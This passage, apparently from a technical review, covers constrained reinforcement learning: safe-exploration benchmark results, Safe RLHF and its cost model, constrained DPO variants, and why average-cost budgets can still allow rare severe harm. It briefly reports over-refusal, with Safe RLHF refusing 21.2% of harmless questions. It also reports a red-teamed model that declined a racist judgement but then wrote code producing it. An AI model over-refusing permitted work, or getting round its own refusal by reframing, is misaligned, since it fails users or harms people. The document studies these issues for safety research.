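The release came with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. *Safety-Gymnasium* gives average results for eight constrained single-agent algorithms on 20 navigation tasks and six velocity tasks, again with a budget of 25. The table below shows how often four of them met the budget. FOCOPS, published in 2020, solves nearly the same trust-region problem as CPO but with simpler approximations.

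| Algorithm | Navigation tasks within budget (of 20) | Of these, with at least half of PPO's return | Velocity tasks within budget (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| CPO | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Navigation was much harder than staying below a speed limit. On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% and the return by 45%, and most algorithms did about equally well. On the navigation tasks, no algorithm in the table met the budget and earned at least half of PPO's return on more than a quarter of the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget on 14 tasks, more than any other algorithm, but on 11 of them it earned less than half of PPO's return.

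The costs of both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian oscillated during training, but PPO-Lagrangian's cost was far from the budget more often than CPO's, both above and below it. Using a PID controller to update the Lagrange multiplier reduced the time spent far above the budget.

CPO no longer looked worse than TRPO-Lagrangian here, partly because the implementation was different. *Safety-Gymnasium* compared SafePO's version of CPO with the one OpenAI had released alongside Safety Gym. On four navigation tasks, the average cost was 1.10 to 1.75 times the budget with SafePO's version and 1.99 to 3.65 times with OpenAI's, so neither version met the budget on any of the tasks. SafePO's version also earned lower returns. On PointButton1 (Point in the level 1 Button task), it had 12% of PPO's return, against 70% for OpenAI's version. CPO's poor showing in 2019 was therefore partly due to OpenAI's implementation.

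The relative returns in such tables also depend on how well the reference algorithm performs. On PointPush1, one constrained algorithm earned 5.3 times the return of unconstrained PPO. A constraint can't raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have been far from solving that task. Reaching half of PPO's return may therefore be harder on some tasks than on others.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

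Newer experiments have replaced the 2023 figures as evidence of how well these algorithms work, but they haven't made the navigation tasks look easy. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each. On PointGoal1, they found the following averages:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|
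| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 |

SAC-Lagrangian combines a Lagrange multiplier with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Only CPO met the budget, but it achieved hardly any return. On PointGoal2 and PointButton1, every policy tested had an average cost of at least 51, and costs in the worst tenth of episodes were several times higher.

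Lagrangian methods did much worse here than in 2019, when they more or less met the budget, and the type of test may explain some of the difference. Ray and colleagues measured cost during training, when the policy draws its actions at random, while Tetteh and Fleming always used the policy's mean action. A policy whose random variation keeps it within budget may exceed the budget without it. Tetteh and Fleming's figures also come from only three or four training runs per algorithm on PointGoal1, and from as few as one on the other tasks.

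Some newer algorithms do better on the easier tasks. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an algorithm called AS-SAC reached a return of 18.1 on a PointGoal task after 3 million steps, with an average cost of 23.3. That cost is uncertain by about 11 either way, so the true average may well exceed 25. On CarButton, AS-SAC kept its average cost at 4.0 but had a return of −1.6, so it had not learned the task.

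The largest recent comparison uses a new benchmark partly based on Safety-Gymnasium. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the simulation onto graphics processors, so experiments that would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium took two weeks. They trained each method ten times on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A method "wins" a task if it has the highest return among the methods that meet the budget of 25.

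| Method | Share of tasks within budget | Wins (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with the remaining budget added to the state | 25% | 1 |
| PPO, unconstrained | 12% | 2 |

P3O is the exact-penalty method described earlier. CRPO has no multiplier and switches between raising the reward and lowering the cost, depending on whether the latest cost estimate is within budget. No method was best at both earning reward and staying within budget. P3O earned the highest return most often but exceeded the budget on more than a quarter of the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian almost always met the budget but seldom earned the highest return, and it was similarly cautious in 2019 and 2023.

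Even this ranking depends on settings unrelated to safety. Tomilin and colleagues found that on one task, lowering PPO's limit on how far the policy can change in one update raised the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81. All three overtook FOCOPS, which had been ahead.

Most of this newer work uses tasks designed to measure safe exploration mainly to find out whether the final policy is safe. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies only after training, Wagner and colleagues explicitly set safe exploration aside, and Tomilin and colleagues reported violations during training only in an appendix.

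### How far the scores can be trusted

Chance affects these comparisons more than researchers usually allow for when choosing the number of training runs. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on their easiest level and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer runs. With three runs, the number used in 2019, the 95% confidence interval was about ±40% of the average score. With five runs, it narrowed to ±22%, and further runs helped little. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% after 20 runs because a learner occasionally failed altogether.

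*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared five pairs of repeated runs on a simulated racing task. Returns within a pair differed by up to 47%, and in four of the five pairs, one run had more than twice the cost of the other at some point in training. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of runs per algorithm on each task. By that standard, none of the rankings above is settled. Large, repeated differences, such as the gap between velocity and navigation tasks, are safer to rely on.

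The budget of 25 is less justified than its wide use suggests. It began as a setting in the 2019 experiments and is still the norm. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses it for ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks as different as steering around hazards and running below a speed limit. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler instead use a budget of 5 in their own simple grid world, and propose measures that combine goals and safety in a single number.

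Wagner and colleagues object to any positive budget where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a collision with a person. They consider positive budgets suitable for gradual harms like wear or battery use. Violations in Safety Gym are closer to these gradual harms. A robot can spend 25 steps in a danger area and carry on with its task, and the cost is the same whether it crosses a painted circle or collides with a moving object. Good results on these tasks are evidence that an algorithm can control how often something mildly bad happens, but much weaker evidence about rare and severe harm, particularly since the main metric is an average over episodes.

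The simulated robots in Safety Gym also have unusually good information, because separate sensors detect each kind of object and the robot doesn't have to work out what is dangerous. When Tomilin and colleagues gave their learners camera images instead, every method they tested earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the budget. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without a constraint.

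Achiam distinguishes testing a learning procedure from testing a product. Safety Gym can show whether a procedure is well designed and correctly programmed, but it can't show that a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards are crude versions of those in robotics and don't represent those in other fields. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power begin by analysing what could go wrong and then set requirements. Testing on a benchmark omits this analysis, because the benchmark's designers have already decided what counts as harm and written it into the cost signal.

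Some AI safety researchers object to constrained learning in general because people who can't write a reward function that captures what they want may do no better with a cost function, in which case the constraint only moves the problem. Ray and colleagues reply that a learner can acquire cost functions from human judgements, just as it can acquire reward functions. They also conjecture that a learned cost would carry over between tasks more easily. For example, a rule against hitting people applies to assembling any product, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. Their experiments don't test this conjecture, because the learners received the correct cost at every step. Ray and colleagues suggest using Safety Gym's tasks to study learners that have to infer the safety requirements from human data.

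## Safe RLHF: helpfulness as reward, harmlessness as constraint

Safety Gym can calculate the cost of every step because its designers specified which contacts count as unsafe. Nobody has such a formula for a language model's answers, so to set a budget for harmful ones, researchers first have to build a cost signal from human judgements. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF* and used the signal to add a constraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chat assistants. To their knowledge, they were the first to combine such a constraint with RLHF.

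### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y) that predicts these choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is:

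σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A response that scores 2 points higher than another thus has an 88% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning, often with PPO, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model's scores become unreliable for unfamiliar text, so a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to the model it started from.

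In CMDP terms, the language model is the policy and the prompt is the state. If a whole response counts as one action, each episode has a single decision, like one of the courier's trips.

A single preference score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which can conflict. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. Annotators who can pick only one winner have to decide which matters more, and they may decide differently.

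### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

In Safe RLHF, annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The procedure comes from a companion project, which *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. Annotators first check a prompt and its response against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. They label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank several responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response must come above every unsafe one.

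The larger version of the BeaverTails dataset has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct prompt-response pairs, and 55% of the labels are "unsafe". The prompts come from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful output. Annotators agreed on 82% of the safety labels but on only 61% of the harmlessness comparisons and 62% of the helpfulness comparisons. Annotators choosing at random between two options would agree about half the time.

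Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement somewhat. In Dai and colleagues' data, agreement was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when annotators gave a single overall preference.

### The cost model and its zero point

The reward model's scores have no meaningful zero. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the model's predictions stay the same. This doesn't matter for a reward, but a budget needs a fixed zero point. The cost model therefore learns from the safety labels as well as the harmlessness rankings.

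For each pair of responses, let y_w be the more harmful one and y_l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for a response with the label "unsafe" and −1 for one with the label "safe". The cost model c(x,y) minimises:

−E[ log σ(c(x,y_w) − c(x,y_l)) ] − E[ log σ(s_w c(x,y_w)) + log σ(s_l c(x,y_l)) ]

The first term has the same form as the reward model's loss, but it compares responses by harmfulness instead of preference. It is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The other two terms push the cost below zero for safe responses and above zero for unsafe ones. For a safe response, the loss from its term is 0.13 at a cost of −2 and 2.13 at a cost of +2. For an unsafe response, these two values swap.

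Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary response that lies on the boundary and has a cost of 0. For a response with cost c, σ(c) is then roughly the probability that an annotator would call it unsafe, which is 50% at a cost of 0, about 5% at −3 and about 95% at +3.

Rankings alone could not supply this boundary, because the safer of two responses may still be harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset, and the model classified 82.2% of the responses marked as safer as unsafe.

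Labels alone did not work well either. Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one per category of harm, and used the highest probability among them as the cost. After training with this cost, the language model beat its earlier version on harmlessness in 64.5% of comparisons, against 82.6% after training with the full cost model. A mild insult and help with a violent crime get the same label, so the cost model can learn which is worse only from the rankings.

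### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues first state the problem with a constraint on every response:

maximise E[r(x,y)], subject to c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

They then replace it with a limit on the average, which is the problem they actually solve:

maximise E[r(x,y)], subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d

Safe RLHF constrains the average cost of responses because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that all possible responses are safe. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, and training samples only a tiny part of it. An average is much easier to constrain, since a batch of responses is enough to estimate it and a single multiplier can enforce the limit. The budget d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the two later rounds.

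Dai and colleagues present the budget as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but it limits the average cost, which controls that probability only loosely. If half of the responses have a cost of −9 and the other half have a cost of +3, the average is −3 and the policy is feasible, yet an annotator would call almost every response with a cost of +3 unsafe. Unlike in Safety Gym, where costs never fall below 0, very safe responses here have negative costs that can offset the costs of harmful ones.

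The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − d)

Here α is the learning rate, and the average cost is a moving average of recent scores. The logarithm keeps λ above zero without a cut-off, but it also makes small multipliers slow to respond. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 3 above the budget, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.13, but from 0.1 to only 0.1012. The penalty therefore returns slowly if λ has shrunk during a long safe period.

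The policy update divides the combined signal by 1 + λ, as SafePO does. Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty equally between reward and cost so that dividing by 1 + λ doesn't weaken the penalty when λ is large.

### Three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B

The experiment began with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 examples to follow instructions. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues collected responses from the current model, had crowdworkers annotate them, trained new reward and cost models, and used those to train the language model. They named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

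Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training set. For example, Beaver-v1 would not judge directly whether someone's race made them a good government official, but it wrote a Python program to do so. Beaver-v3 refused the same request.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings. The table shows Beaver-v3's Elo gain over Alpaca-7B.

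| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | +364 | +238 |
| GPT-4 | +245 | +268 |

On the usual Elo scale, a 238-point lead corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons, and a 364-point lead to about 89%. The model therefore became safer without becoming less helpful, which it could not have done by refusing every request.

These gains show the whole procedure works on a small model, but they don't isolate the effect of the constraint. Beaver-v3 also had three rounds of new human data and two rounds of red-teaming that Alpaca-7B lacked. The crowdworkers who judged the results belonged to the team that had labelled the training data, so the 2.45% reflects the standards the model had learned. The evaluation prompts were also similar to the training prompts, and included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase.

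All conversations consisted of one prompt and one response, so the test did not cover users who assemble dangerous instructions over several harmless-looking questions. Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work and recommend supplementing training with checks before and after the model responds.

### The comparison with seven fixed weights

To test the constraint itself, Dai and colleagues trained models on r(x,y) − w c(x,y) with the penalty weight w fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these still improved less than the model trained with a learned multiplier.

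In theory, a fixed weight should have been able to match the multiplier. If β is the strength of the KL penalty and π_ref is the starting model, the best policy for a given λ is:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − λ c(x,y)) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives exactly one best policy for each λ, because the KL penalty breaks ties as the entropy bonus did for the courier. A fixed weight equal to the correct multiplier would therefore produce the constrained optimum.

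The learned multiplier's lead must then have another explanation. The seven weights were far apart, and a value between them might have done better. A few passes of PPO also don't produce the ideal policy π_λ, so a weight that changes during training can give a different result from a fixed one. Dai and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance may also have contributed. The comparison supports using the multiplier to avoid a search over weights, as does the evidence from other tasks, but it is weak evidence that no fixed weight could do as well.

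### Why the constraint depends on the cost model

Training enforces the budget on the cost model's scores, and these differ from actual harm:

average harm = average cost score + average error of the cost model

The multiplier controls only the first term on the right-hand side. On test data from all three rounds, a final "unified" cost model gave the correct sign to 85.83% of responses and ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly. The first round's cost model had classified 95.62% of responses correctly, but the second round's, whose data included red-teaming prompts, classified 84.54% correctly.

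An error rate of 14% matters more once most responses are safe. Suppose the unified cost model is wrong equally often about harmful and harmless responses, and 2.45% of 1,000 responses are harmful. It would then give a positive cost to about 21 of the 25 harmful responses, but also to about 138 harmless ones, so most of the responses it scored as harmful would be false alarms.

Training can make harmful responses that the cost model misses more common than they are in a test set. A response that is helpful, harmful and wrongly scored as safe has a high reward and a low cost, so the algorithm raises its probability. New annotations in each round can correct some of these errors, but only if the annotators see the responses.

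A stricter budget can compensate for a cost model that scores everything a little too low, but not for one that fails to recognise a kind of harm. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that BeaverTails has few examples of child abuse and animal abuse, that its 14 categories may not cover every harm, and that the annotators came from similar cultural backgrounds.

False alarms are also a problem, because they teach the language model to avoid harmless answers. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that the Safe RLHF cost model gave a cost of 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", and 0.80 to a reply advising a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith. They argue that the cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors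 are.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the ranking term. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so they expect the rankings to outweigh the labels and push the costs of some safe responses above zero. The loss that Dai and colleagues published doesn't have this imbalance, because it includes the labels of both responses in every comparison. The rankings and labels also need not conflict. For example, costs of −1, −2 and −3 for three safe responses satisfy all the rankings and all the labels. Noisy annotations and the limits of the network are more likely sources of error.

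*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) repeated Safe RLHF on newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found signs of excessive caution. Safe RLHF refused 21.2% of harmless factual questions, while two methods without reinforcement learning refused fewer than 7%. Results also depended heavily on the starting model. GPT-4o ranked Safe RLHF second of five methods for helpfulness with Llama-3.1-8B, but last with Mistral-7B. Liang and colleagues were testing their own competing method, which adds separately learned changes for helpfulness and harmlessness to a model's parameters. Users can adjust the strength of each change afterwards, but the method has no cost budget.

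### Constrained versions of direct preference optimisation

Later researchers kept the limit on average cost and looked for a cheaper way to train under it. Several started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on human comparisons without reinforcement learning. DPO rearranges the formula for the best policy. With λ = 0, it becomes:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

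The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. The remaining term contains only the language model's probabilities. Training can therefore fit the comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO doesn't work directly with a constraint, because annotators compared responses for helpfulness and for harm, but never for the combination r − λc. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduces C-DPO, which generates the missing comparisons. It scores both responses in each pair with trained reward and cost models, then samples a new winner based on r − λc. It then runs DPO on the relabeled pairs, measures the resulting model's average cost and updates λ.

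The C-DPO experiments used Llama-2-7B with a cost budget of 0 and 2,000 prompts, with five responses to each. Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models supplied the scores. The figures after ± show the spread.

| Model | Reward | Cost (budget 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
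| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

C-DPO with λ = 0.4 used almost the whole cost budget and earned far more reward than Beaver-v1, whose average cost was well below the budget. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Beaver-v1 started from the older Alpaca-7B. C-DPO's costs also vary widely between responses. If they were distributed symmetrically around their mean of −0.58, nearly half of the responses would have a positive cost, even though the model meets its budget on average. Liu and colleagues note that their objective focuses on the average and takes little account of this variation.

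C-DPO still needs three trained networks, for reward, cost and policy. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduced this to two. They first train one model for helpfulness with ordinary DPO, so that its probabilities contain the reward. They then solve the policy formula for the cost:

c(x,y) = ( r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) / λ + a term that depends only on x

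The first model supplies r, and the new policy π is the only unknown. For a given λ, fitting this expression to the harmlessness comparisons trains the policy without a cost model.

Du and colleagues prove that both the loss of reward and the excess over the budget shrink towards zero, given enough updates and feedback and suitably varied data. The theorem covers the average iterate, not the final policy. Its error bound grows with the number of possible prompts times the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for text. The theorem therefore guarantees little about a real language model trained on a realistic amount of data.

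In most of their experiments, Du and colleagues fixed λ between 1 and 4. A version that adjusted λ did better, but it again needed a cost model to measure the average cost. Beaver-v3 still had the best scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, but the new method did better on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. The reward and cost models that assigned these scores came from the first round of the Beaver project, which may favour Beaver-v3. The main advantage of the new method is that it needs less memory. Most of its experiments ran on a single graphics processor, which Du and colleagues say is not possible for Beaver-v3.

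*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests another optimiser on the same average-cost problem, with a language model of only 70 million parameters.

### Setting the multiplier without retraining

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and choose only λ. Their method, LARA, relies on the formula for π_λ. With a KL penalty, the dual function has an explicit form that involves only responses from the starting model:

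D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_y[ exp( (r(x,y) − λ c(x,y)) / β ) ] ] + λd

The slope of D is the budget minus the average cost of π_λ. Since D is convex, this average cost never increases as λ rises. LARA takes a small set of prompts, samples several responses to each, and uses bisection to find the λ at which the average cost equals the budget.

The simplest way to use the result is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. Changing the budget requires only a new search for λ, but the model must generate N responses for every answer.

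Chittepu and colleagues tested this on two models with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In all three, the average cost of the selected responses exceeded the budget when λ was below the calculated value, and when λ was above it, the responses met the budget but were less helpful than they needed to be. This check matters more than the theory because best-of-N selection is not identical to sampling from π_λ. For methods that steer the model one piece of text at a time, they offer the calculated λ only as a rule of thumb.

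Safe RLHF still achieved the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness in their comparison, according to both the Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini. The Beaver scores changed a great deal between λ = 0 and larger values, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N responses hardly changed.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge the two qualities. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. But the same pattern would appear if a larger λ mostly improved the cost scores without making the responses much safer. The reward and cost models that LARA used for selection were trained on BeaverTails, so they probably share some errors with the Beaver judges. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

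LARA also clearly shows that an average-cost budget applies to a particular mix of prompts. Adding harmless prompts to the calibration set lowers the average cost, which allows a smaller λ and therefore more harmful answers to dangerous prompts. If users later ask more dangerous questions than the calibration set contained, the average cost can exceed the budget even though the system hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using one of the higher resulting values of λ, but they don't analyse how well this works.

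### Constraints in deployed models

The experiments with Safe RLHF, C-DPO, primal-dual DPO and LARA all used research models with at most 8 billion parameters. None of these studies identifies a commercial model trained under an explicit cost budget.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward falls in proportion to the severity of unsafe output and rises with helpfulness, including the helpfulness of a safe alternative to what the user requested. This resembles a penalty more than a constraint, because harm and helpfulness enter one reward and the description includes neither a numerical budget nor a learned multiplier. OpenAI may still have chosen the size of the penalty to meet an internal limit, and the paper doesn't cover other companies. It therefore remains unclear whether any current commercial model was trained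 with a method like Safe RLHF.

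## What an expected-cost constraint still permits

An expected-cost constraint limits cost averaged over episodes or responses, and nearly every method described so far relies on one. The usual objection is that an average can look acceptable while a few episodes are disastrous. To test this objection on its own, assume that the learner knows what every outcome costs and how often it happens. (A learner that estimates the average from experience may never sample the disaster, which is a separate problem.)

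### Two fast routes with the same average

The courier robot's fast route has an average cost of 4. Suppose this average could arise in either of two ways:

- In the scuff version, the robot scrapes a wall on every trip, at a cost of 4.
- In the crash version, 999 trips in 1,000 cost nothing, and on the remaining trip the robot crashes, at a cost of 4,000.

If the owner raises the budget from 1 to 4, the robot may take the fast route on every trip in both versions, for a reward of 10. The two versions have the same expected reward and expected cost, and therefore the same Lagrangian. Over a million trips, the robot causes a million scrapes in one version and about 1,000 crashes in the other.

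Tetteh and Fleming criticize expected-cost constraints with the example of a policy that costs nothing in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy may violate safety in every run as long as the total stays below the threshold. They consider such a constraint unsuitable for driving, where even one collision is too many.

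### The reply from Markov's inequality

The best reply is that an average also limits how often large costs can occur, provided that costs are never negative. Let C be the cost of an episode. Episodes that cost at least k contribute at least k × P(C ≥ k) to the average, and the remaining episodes can't lower it. If the average is at most d, it follows that:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ d/k

This is Markov's inequality. With d = 4 and k = 4,000, it limits crashes to one trip in 1,000, which is the rate in the crash version. The limit is lower for costlier crashes, so one costing 40,000 could happen on at most one trip in 10,000.

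The same limit applies to the critics' own examples. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, object that a policy with no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of L in the rest satisfies the constraint whenever 0.05L is within the budget. Under that condition, L can't exceed 20 times the budget.

Anyone who still finds the crash version worse may think that a cost of 4,000 is too low for a crash, since it makes one crash only as bad as 1,000 scuffs. If the owner thinks a crash is as bad as 10,000 scuffs, it should cost 40,000, and the fast route then has an average cost of 40. Under a budget of 4, the robot may take that route on only a tenth of trips, which reduces crashes to one trip in 10,000 and the average reward to 6.4.

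A designer can also use the inequality to limit the probability of any harm. If each unsafe step costs 1, setting k = 1 shows that when the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the probability of one or more is also at most δ. Chen and colleagues state this result, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 2015 paper by Ono and co-workers. To keep the probability of harm to at most 1% this way, the budget has to be 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, which is 2,500 times stricter than the usual Safety Gym budget of 25. A budget of 0 rules out any positive probability of harm.

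Such a budget can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping into a danger area and then needs 50 steps to get out. It meets a 1% limit on the probability of entering, but its expected number of steps in the area is 0.5, so a budget of 0.01 excludes its policy. The designer can avoid this problem by assigning a cost of 1 only on the first entry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses a cost of this kind for a failure that can occur at most once in an episode. Without discounting, the expected cost then equals the probability of failure.

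Markov's inequality is much less useful for harms only slightly above the budget. With a budget of 4, a policy may cost 5 on 80% of trips. The reply therefore works best for catastrophes, the harms the critics care about most, because k is then far larger than d.

### Four ways to lose the protection

Markov's inequality limits the probability of a high recorded cost, averaged over all trips. It limits the probability of a crash only if the recorded cost includes each crash in full, no negative cost offsets it and discounting doesn't shrink it. Even then, the limit applies to all trips together and not to any particular group. The table shows what a budget of 4 allows when one of these conditions fails.

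| How the designer records and averages the cost | Highest crash probability allowed |
|---|---|
| Crash costs 4,000, other trips cost nothing | 0.1% |
| Cost per trip capped at 10 | 40% |
| Trips without a crash cost −100 | 2.5% |
| Crash at step 500, discounted at 0.99 per step | 15% |
| All crashes in a district with 1% of trips | 10% in that district |

**Capped costs and counts.** If recorded costs are capped at 10, the original crash version averages only 0.01, so the constraint would allow 400 times as many crashes. Counting violations ignores severity entirely. If a scuff and a crash each count as one violation, the scuff version averages one violation per trip and the crash version 0.001. A budget of 0.5 would then rule out scraping the wall on every trip but allow the robot to take the route that risks a crash every time.

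Most benchmark costs count violations without measuring their severity. In the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, exceeding a speed limit, touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving the permitted area each have a fixed cost per step, however large the violation. Only the costs for rising too high and for entering some hazard regions grow with the violation. In Safety Gym, an average cost limit of 25 per episode restricts long stretches of unsafe behaviour, since at most 5% of episodes can have a cost of 500 or more, but it doesn't limit how severe any one violation is. For their own tests, Hou and colleagues replaced the built-in costs with a small cost for each action and an occasional spike, also of fixed size.

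Unlike capping costs, rescaling them does no harm. Wachi and colleagues assume that every cost lies between 0 and 1. The courier's owner can satisfy this by dividing the costs and the budget by 4,000, so that a crash costs 1, a scuff costs 0.001 and the budget is 0.001. A crash still costs 1,000 times as much as a scuff, and the same policies remain feasible.

**Negative costs.** With a cost model like Safe RLHF's, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose a language model gives 95 responses with a cost of −1 and five with a cost of +10. The average is −0.45, which meets a budget of 0, although one response in 20 is clearly harmful. Markov's inequality doesn't apply directly, because the safe responses now lower the average. If no response costs less than −m, adding m to every cost gives a weaker version:

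P(C ≥ k) ≤ (d + m)/(k + m)

With a budget of 0 and a lowest possible cost of −1, up to 9% of responses may cost +10. If the lowest cost is −2, the limit rises to 17%. A model can therefore give a larger share of harmful answers and still meet the budget if it makes its harmless answers more cautious. If costs have no lower bound, any share of harmful responses below 100% can meet the budget.

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting "safety compensation" and demonstrate it in training. They began with a language model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. This is expected under the multiplier rule, which does not raise λ while the average is below the budget.

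Costs can also cancel within an episode, even if they are never negative. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) points out that when a limit applies to the whole episode, steps below the threshold make up for steps above it. A car that must average at most 50 kilometres per hour can drive at 30 for half the time and at 70 for the other half. Markov's inequality is little help here, because 70 is so close to 50 that the bound still allows the car to drive at 70 up to 71% of the time.

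**Discounting.** At γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a crash that costs 4,000 at that step adds only about 26 to the discounted total. A policy can therefore meet its budget by postponing harm instead of preventing it, for example by skipping maintenance that matters only late in the episode.

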